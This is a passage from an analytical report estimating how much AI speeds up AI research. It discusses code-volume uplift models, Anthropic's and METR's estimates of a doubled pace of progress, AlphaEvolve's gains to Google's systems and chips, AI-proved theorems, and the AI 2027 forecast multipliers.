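The last bracket is zero when $m$ is 2, so $M = e^2$, or about 7.4. Because eight is close to this value, moving $\sigma$ by a whole unit changes the uplift by only about 2%. Between $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. Kwa calls this a "fun mathematical coincidence", and it depends on the number eight rather than on anything about AI research.

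The estimate is less stable if some code matters more than other code. AI probably speeds up writing routine scripts more than writing the code for a large, expensive experiment. In one of Kwa's examples, AI makes low-stakes code about 14 times as fast to write and high-stakes code only 2.4 times as fast. Across the plausible cases, accounting for this difference lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

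Wordy code could lower the uplift estimate further. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes had an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the eightfold increase in lines is only a 4.4-fold increase after correcting for wordiness, and the estimated uplift falls to about 2.

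Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code in the first of these quarters, so a switch to wordier AI code can't explain most of the later rise. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2. Kwa's central guess for the uplift, considering all this, is about 2.5.

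With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 gives a progress speedup of about 1.8, and an uplift of 2 gives about 1.5.

### The same calculation at 45 times the code

Three months later, Anthropic put code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The figures below for that increase are new calculations using Kwa's formulas, not Kwa's published results. They assume that half of research time originally went to coding and that the new count of code is comparable with the earlier one, which is doubtful.

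With $\sigma = 1$, the uplift is $\sqrt{45}$, or about 6.7, and the speedup is $6.7^{0.55}$, or just under 2.9. Other values of $\sigma$ now give very different answers:

| *σ* | Uplift at 8× code (Kwa) | Uplift at 45× code | Share of time now spent coding at 45× | Research speedup at 45× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 19% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% | 2.8 |
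| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% | 4.0 |

At 45, the estimate is about forty times as sensitive to $\sigma$ as it was at 8. The coincidence that made Kwa's answer stable no longer holds, and any speedup from 2 to 4 fits the same code count.

Time records could narrow this down. If Anthropic's engineers still spend about half their time on coding, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and the middle row is about right. But coding is hard to define when people mostly direct agents. Padding is also a bigger concern than before because, as Kwa points out, researchers who produce code very quickly may have no time to read it, which could let it grow even longer. If only a fifth of the 45-fold increase were useful code, the uplift at $\sigma = 1$ would be 3, only slightly more than Kwa's figure for the second quarter.

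### Would a fourfold gain double progress?

Anthropic's staff survey offered a more direct way to estimate the same quantity. The company reported it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's abilities, quotes the company's conclusion that a fourfold gain for staff sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two.

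Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, objected to both the fourfold figure and the conversion. Taken literally, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed the real figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. There is some reason to doubt the poll's results, because respondents chose from fixed options and saw an example with an uplift of 1.25, which may have influenced their answers.

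If the fourfold figure were true, Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would drop from four years to about 1.3. An Automated Coder is an AI that codes well enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate would drop mostly because AI would already be much closer to this milestone than he had thought, and less because he would expect faster progress towards it.

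Greenblatt's conversion has a step that Kwa leaves out. Better research speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from algorithms, which Greenblatt puts at two-thirds. The other third comes from larger training runs. The overall speedup is therefore

$$S = \tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A fourfold uplift makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall speed of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's uplift of 2.8 gives an overall speedup of 1.5 instead of 1.8, and the range in the table above becomes 1.7 to 3.0.

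Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Under Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Greenblatt asked the company to publish the model behind its claim or let outsiders review it.

Anthropic's number isn't absurd, though, because it would follow from Greenblatt's formula with a labour exponent of about 0.25 instead of 0.55, and METR's simple timelines model uses exponents from 0.1 to 0.35. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible. The same fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast with 0.7, so even a perfect survey wouldn't settle whether the pace of progress had doubled.

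### Anthropic's changing answer

In April 2026, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of research as "well short" of a sustained doubling. By August, its risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before, because models had begun to score too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

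*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the confidential report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2.

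The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for meeting the threshold. First, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, automated research must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

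In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

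### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5 is the best outside evidence of how much faster AI progress has become, because its staff could compare models that nobody outside Anthropic had seen. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

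Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it could access, which includes measurements from each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and its forecasts for a future model. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on results that Anthropic had produced.

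METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company calculates from public and private benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

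That interval covers only the noise around one way of fitting the data. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Someone who can see only released models could still attribute most of the change to a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared.

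These estimates concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Research taste may have improved more slowly, and a doubling on the index doesn't mean that models became useful twice as fast in open-ended work. But saturated tests make recent progress look smaller than it was. Kinniment and colleagues reported two weeks later that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

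METR also found other evidence more convincing than the index, but Anthropic removed most of that evidence. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, although it couldn't describe some of the omissions clearly without revealing what they were. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

A reader can therefore check the figure of 1.9 to some extent but has to take METR's overall judgement on trust. METR's independence and its earlier willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports are reasons to trust it. Its staff also do not seem to have been looking for this result, since Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

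### How much of the change AI caused

The 1.9 figure measures the total change in pace between two periods, so it includes the effects of everything that changed at Anthropic in between: better AI tools, more staff, more chips and new training methods. The progress speedup instead compares today's pace with what the same company would achieve today without AI.

METR separately guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, with other causes adding the rest. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that the material Anthropic removed includes the reasons for it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

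Training compute isn't the only kind, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's figure gives AI credit for what additional experiments achieved. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test them on. Suppose that researchers become $K$ times as productive and Anthropic also multiplies its experiment compute by $K$. In Greenblatt's formula, research then speeds up by

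$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

Labour contributes 55% of this (measured in logarithms) and compute the other 45%. If that split is applied to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration. AI's help to researchers would then have raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.3, and the extra compute and everything else would together have raised it by more.

Tadepalli infers the increase in Anthropic's experiment compute from what would be profitable, and doesn't show that the company actually increased it by that much. The inference depends on each additional chip costing Anthropic about the same. If the company had to take chips away from training or from paying customers, it would have added fewer to experiments, and AI would account for more of the speedup.

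The meaning of "caused by AI" is also unclear. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had less compute too, and METR's larger share is the better description. If it would have bought them anyway with its growing revenue, Tadepalli's smaller share is better. This matters in practice because a rule limiting experiment compute could remove much of the acceleration only if compute, and not just AI labour, was producing it.

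Cotra works in the other direction, using the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much AI has boosted researchers' labour. If algorithms are only one source of progress, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the total to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because both the overall speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the boost to labour must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or between 4 and 9 times.

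Sustaining progress at twice the old rate takes even more help from AI, and that help has to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than it already does. Cotra therefore puts today's uplift at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it appears, because an estimate with a several-fold range is consistent with many values. Cotra's calculation also attributes most of the doubling to AI. If AI contributed a factor of 1.7, Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of only about 3.7, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. With the much smaller labour exponent implied by Anthropic's statement in April, it would require around 18. An uplift of several-fold now seems more likely than Greenblatt's earlier guess of 1.55, but the evidence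 can't distinguish an uplift of 4 from one of 10.

### Other explanations for the steeper trend

Growth in capability scores has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Coding agents were still weak at the time. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering and get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

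This suggests a less dramatic reading of METR's result. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If the industry had sped up once from reasoning models and again from AI assistance, the leading trend should now be about four times as steep as the original. Instead, each company appears to have doubled its pace once, at different times. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI did.

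METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. The two readings lead to different predictions. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its break in 2024, as expected from a new training method, whereas a strengthening alternating loop should make Anthropic's trend curve upward.

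When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated how much the slope had changed, and the result depended on where it placed the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports both estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in the smaller Opus family, was then back on the old trend.

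Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It also argued that any AI contribution would have come from an earlier model than Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought this second argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more.

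A jump alone no longer fits once METR's later data is included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score less than two points from them, so they may be versions of the same models. In that case, the graph contains less independent evidence than its number of data points suggests.

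More frequent releases can make AI progress look faster even when the underlying pace is unchanged. To guard against this, one of the methods Epoch AI uses to test for acceleration draws a line between successive records instead of treating each as a sudden step. Epoch AI also fits eight curves to the data, the first of which assumes a constant rate of progress.

### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

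On December 4, Anthropic published another long-run measure, the *pretraining loss* of its models over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. OpenAI had published its own curve two weeks earlier.

Loss is useful here because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's acceleration came entirely from reinforcement learning, its capability scores should have risen faster without a matching change in loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models on the charts, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the capability index, so at least one recent advance also involved the first stage of training. But a single model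 is weak evidence of a faster trend, and a larger training run can also lower the loss.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms, although he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise said that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cautions that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more than $10^{26}$ operations, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

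Kaplan's account supports METR's finding that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It also affects Greenblatt's conversion, which attributes a third of progress to larger training runs. If algorithms supply 90% of Anthropic's progress instead of two-thirds, a fourfold researcher uplift is enough to double the overall pace, compared with the 5.3-fold uplift Greenblatt's conversion requires.

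Research produces better algorithms whether people or AI systems do it. People found many of them in the years when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and they had to run experiments on the company's chips to find them. A loss curve can show that Anthropic is finding better methods faster, but not how many it would have found without Claude.

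## AI in science and chip design: which gains return to AI development

Scientists in most fields now use AI, and their publication records cover far more people than any AI company employs. The alternating loop depends on whether AI made these scientists more productive and whether their results help anyone build better AI. For example, AI may help a biologist publish twice as many papers about beetles, but those papers won't speed up the development of the next AI model.

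### More papers, but not always better ones

The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 of them (0.75%) as using AI methods, from their titles and abstracts. For most of this period, "AI" meant older kinds of machine learning, not chatbots.

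Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an estimated 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

The threefold difference is poor evidence of how much AI helped. Well-funded laboratories may adopt AI earlier and would publish more anyway. The way AI users are counted may also inflate the difference, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to use AI in at least one of them. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI and AI had no effect on output, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as an AI user, against 7% for a scientist with 10. Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, but they acknowledge that they can't fully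 establish that AI caused it.

Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of research by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers spanned 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards established problems with plenty of data. The difference in breadth is small, though, and comparing AI papers with other papers can't show that science as a whole has narrowed.

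The study leaves out computer science and mathematics, where most research on AI methods appears. But AI researchers could be similarly tempted to work on whatever their agents do well, such as problems that can be scored quickly and automatically.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed individual authors over time, which removes some of the differences between people. They used 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and identified the words it favoured. They then compared each author's output before and after the first sign of AI use, relative to similar authors who showed none. Output rose by 36% in a repository for mathematics, physics and related fields, 53% in one for biology and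 60% in one for social science.

An author counts as an adopter only after posting a paper, so the apparent start of AI use may coincide with a productive period. But the models used then were much weaker than today's, so the current effect could be larger.

Much of the gain probably came from faster writing. The gain was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are more likely to write in a second language, reaching up to 89%. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it was between 24% and 46%. Faster writing does little to speed up the alternating loop, because an AI company can use a new training method without writing a paper about it.

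Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship reversed. This finding is more relevant to AI research than their productivity estimates, which excluded core AI fields, because they found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers are therefore losing one of their rough guides to quality while the number of papers grows, which is much the same problem that software companies have with code review.

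### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Paper counts can't show whether AI leads to more discoveries. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that appeared to answer this question. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries at a materials science laboratory but made the scientists less happy with their work. According to Futurism, The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic".

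Acemoglu and fellow MIT economist David Autor later came to doubt the paper and took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and alerted the journal considering it. MIT didn't explain what the review had found, citing student privacy law. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT.

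The paper had influenced discussion of AI and science for about six months without passing peer review. For the last three of those months, MIT was reviewing it or had finished its review, and the public didn't know. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report among its sources on the case, so the paper had apparently reached Congress's researchers by then.

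Forecasters who relied on the paper should drop it completely instead of giving it less weight. Its withdrawal isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. The case is a reason to be careful with surprising results from a single workplace when outsiders can't inspect the data. Most of the figures that AI companies publish about themselves also come from a single workplace and rest on data outsiders can't inspect, although there is no sign of similar misconduct.

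### AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's own systems

AI can return gains to AI development more directly by improving the computers and code that companies use to train models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that has done this at Google. An engineer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each new version. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and a database keeps the higher-scoring versions for the models to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection.

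| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Benefit to AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of worldwide compute | More compute for all uses |
| A calculation in Gemini's training | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention, a calculation in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster | Cheaper AI models to run |
| A circuit in a Google AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits, with no overall figure | Slightly more efficient future chips |

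The scheduling problem arises because a machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which no other job can then use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines so that less capacity is wasted. By May 2025, Google had been using the formula for over a year.

An extra 0.7% of compute is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would make research only about 0.3% faster, given the exponent of 0.45 that Greenblatt assigns to compute. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that METR assumes, a company adds 0.7% to its compute in less than three days.

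Speeding up the calculation by 23% cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the speedup affected only one part of training, as Amdahl's law describes. The two figures imply that the calculation took up about 5% of training time. A 1% reduction saves about a day on a three-month training run. AlphaEvolve saved more of the engineers' time, cutting this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

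By 2025 Gemini was helping to train its own successors, but the effect was weak. The AlphaEvolve paper describes the gains as moderate and the feedback as taking months. A one-off gain of 1% doesn't make the next gain much easier to find. For progress to accelerate, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding improvements, and the resulting models would have to make it noticeably better at finding more.

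Larger gains are possible on code that engineers have worked on less, as in Anthropic's training-code test. Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

People still had to decide what counted as a good solution, and faster search helps less when that takes months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and adjusting the scoring. For example, if the scoring measures speed but not accuracy, AlphaEvolve may produce a fast program that gives wrong answers. The experts often learned what they wanted only after seeing the first results.

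### Why better chips take longer to help

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. AlphaEvolve's modest first contribution to them was to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, a change that software in a later design step would have made anyway. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuits as so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into the silicon.

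AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months. Another company, Substrate, used it to speed up simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, by a multiple that Google DeepMind doesn't specify. These results save design time, but there is no published figure for how much faster or cheaper the finished TPUs are as a result, so the savings are hard to compare with the software gains.

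A company can install a better scheduling formula across its data centres as soon as the formula passes its tests, and remove it if something goes wrong. An improvement to a chip is useful only after engineers have finished and checked the rest of the design, a factory has made the chips, and technicians have installed them. The checks need to be stricter because nobody can change a circuit after it is manufactured. Designing a specialised chip often takes years, and saving a few months on one part of the work may not make the chip ready any sooner if another part takes longer.

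Suppose a chip takes three years to get from design to widespread use, while a round of software improvement takes six months. A company would complete six rounds before the chip could help. Chips it installed in 2029 would have been designed with the AI tools of 2026. Likewise, most of the effect of recent models on hardware has yet to appear.

A new design also improves only the chips that a company buys from then on. If AI makes a chip 10% more efficient and the company buys only that chip while its compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the new chips would supply about 62% of the total after a year, and the whole stock would be roughly 6% more efficient. If the company kept its total compute constant and replaced a fifth of it each year, the gain after a year would be 2%. Buying chips faster therefore spreads the benefit sooner, but only once the new chips are available.

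Hardware gains still matter over several years because a better chip speeds up every program that runs on it. Growth models that link chips and software include this effect.

### Mathematics can move faster

Mathematicians don't have to wait for factories, and a computer can check their finished work. AI can make quick progress under these conditions, as it did on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008.

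The conjecture is about how many times a computer needs to read its input. Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers, usually because the input contains a hidden pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether this was also possible for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern.

They turned this into a question about polynomials. After $T$ reads, the probability that a quantum computer outputs "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, whose degree $d$ is at most $2T$. Let $v$ be the variance of this polynomial, a measure of how much its value changes from one input to another. The conjecture was that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$. If so, an ordinary computer could read an influential bit, find the next one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly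 mattered. It would need more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

In August 2026, four researchers at Stanford proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, then proved the full conjecture by the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

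Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls an attempted proof from 2019 that was wrong. This time, Aaronson was confident in the result before understanding the proof, because Lean had accepted it and other experts had gone through it. An AI system can use a proof checker like Lean to discard bad arguments without waiting for an expert to read each one.

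Progress can also be uneven from month to month. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes giving GPT-5.5 a problem that had been open since Yuen's partial result in 2016. GPT-5.5 made little progress, but about a month later OpenAI had a proof produced by its AI. OpenAI used a different model and may have used far more compute, so the comparison doesn't measure one month of improvement, but it shows how quickly a test of one public model can become a poor guide to what AI can do.

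By late November, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled VP ≠ VNP, a central question about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people may need years to understand the solutions.

#### Whether theorems help build AI

The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem has no obvious use in AI development. It rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts already doubted, and Aaronson stresses that it doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

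Another result looks more useful, because training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). In October 2026, OpenAI found a method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in which the number of arithmetic operations grows roughly as $n^{9/4}$, compared with $n^3$ for the ordinary method. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, $n^3$ is a trillion and $n^{9/4}$ is a billion, which suggests a thousandfold reduction.

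The exponent of a matrix multiplication method describes only how quickly the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the question is how few operations multiplication can need in principle. If OpenAI's new method, with its claimed exponent of 9/4, starts with a million times as many operations as the ordinary one, it would be slower at practical sizes. Methods with low exponents have often had this problem. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete version of the method, which should make its practical speed easier to study. For now, AlphaEvolve's better arrangement of ordinary matrix multiplication has done more for AI training.

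Mathematics may help AI development more through training, because proof checkers can supply the automatic reward that reinforcement learning needs. A model trained this way may or may not also get better at choosing experiments.

#### Sciences that need physical experiments

A chemist can't settle most questions by running a checker. If making and testing samples takes nine months of a twelve-month project, AI that does everything else instantly makes the chemist only a third faster. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, quotes an apt comparison between using AI to speed up science and adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

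AI can sometimes replace part of the physical work with simulation. The software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of forces between atoms about four times as fast, which it says lets customers screen molecules in days instead of months. Customers still have to make the promising molecules and test them. *AI in Science* forecasts that the benefit will vary between fields and stages of research, with more help from design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, than from tools for generating questions.

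Ideas in AI research are easier to test than those in chemistry but harder than those in mathematics. The experiments run on computers, so agents can do thousands of small ones without handling lab equipment. However, no tool can confirm that an idea that works in a small model will also work in a large one, as Lean can confirm a proof, so researchers may have to use scarce chips for weeks to find out.

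## Forecasts that include the loop

Forecasting when AI will be able to do a job requires assuming how fast AI will improve, and so how much it will help its own developers along the way. Two forecasters who agree about chips, staff and today's models can still make forecasts that differ by years if only one expects large speedups before full automation. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published its assumptions about these speedups since 2025 and has changed them several times, in both directions.

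### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

The group's best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up its research. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. That multiple rises to 3 in January 2027, to 4 in March, when AI becomes superhuman at coding, and to about 50 in September. By the end of 2027, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually every cognitive task.

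The group calls these figures *progress multipliers*. They measure only how much faster algorithms improve, and exclude the company's gains from buying more chips.

To date the steps after coding automation, the team estimated how long each would take if people did all the research, then shortened that time by a multiplier that rose as the work went on. In a simplified version, people would need time $H$, and the multiplier rises from $m_1$ to $m_2$ by equal percentages for equal amounts of work. The step then takes

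$$T = H\,\frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

Research that would take humans four years takes less than five months if the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, but almost 16 months if it rises from 2 to 5. Most of the speed in the story therefore comes from the multipliers, which the team estimated itself.

The team thought the year in the title was the most likely one, but their medians were later. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of speed. The most likely year can come well before the median because progress can run decades behind the plan but only a year or two ahead of it.

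### Why the December 2025 forecast was later

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's forecasting model and predicted full coding automation about three to five years later. The comparison uses a demanding milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted this milestone for January 2027 if growth in time horizons kept speeding up, or September 2028 if they grew at a steady rate. The new model predicted December 2031.

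The group broke down the larger of these two differences, five years:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The third change also weakens the loop, because extra AI labour achieves less when it has to wait for chips. With that change included, about three of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up its own development less. New evidence that measured time horizons had grown more slowly than the team expected accounted for only 0.6 years.

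Part of the first change was a correction for diminishing returns. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever. Suppose that $\beta$ in the research equation is 1 and that software doubles every six months without AI's help. A permanent doubling of research output would at first make software double every three months. But the company would use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace would slow back towards one doubling every six months. The company would end up one doubling, or six months, ahead of its old schedule and stay there. To gain more time, it would need AI's help to keep growing.

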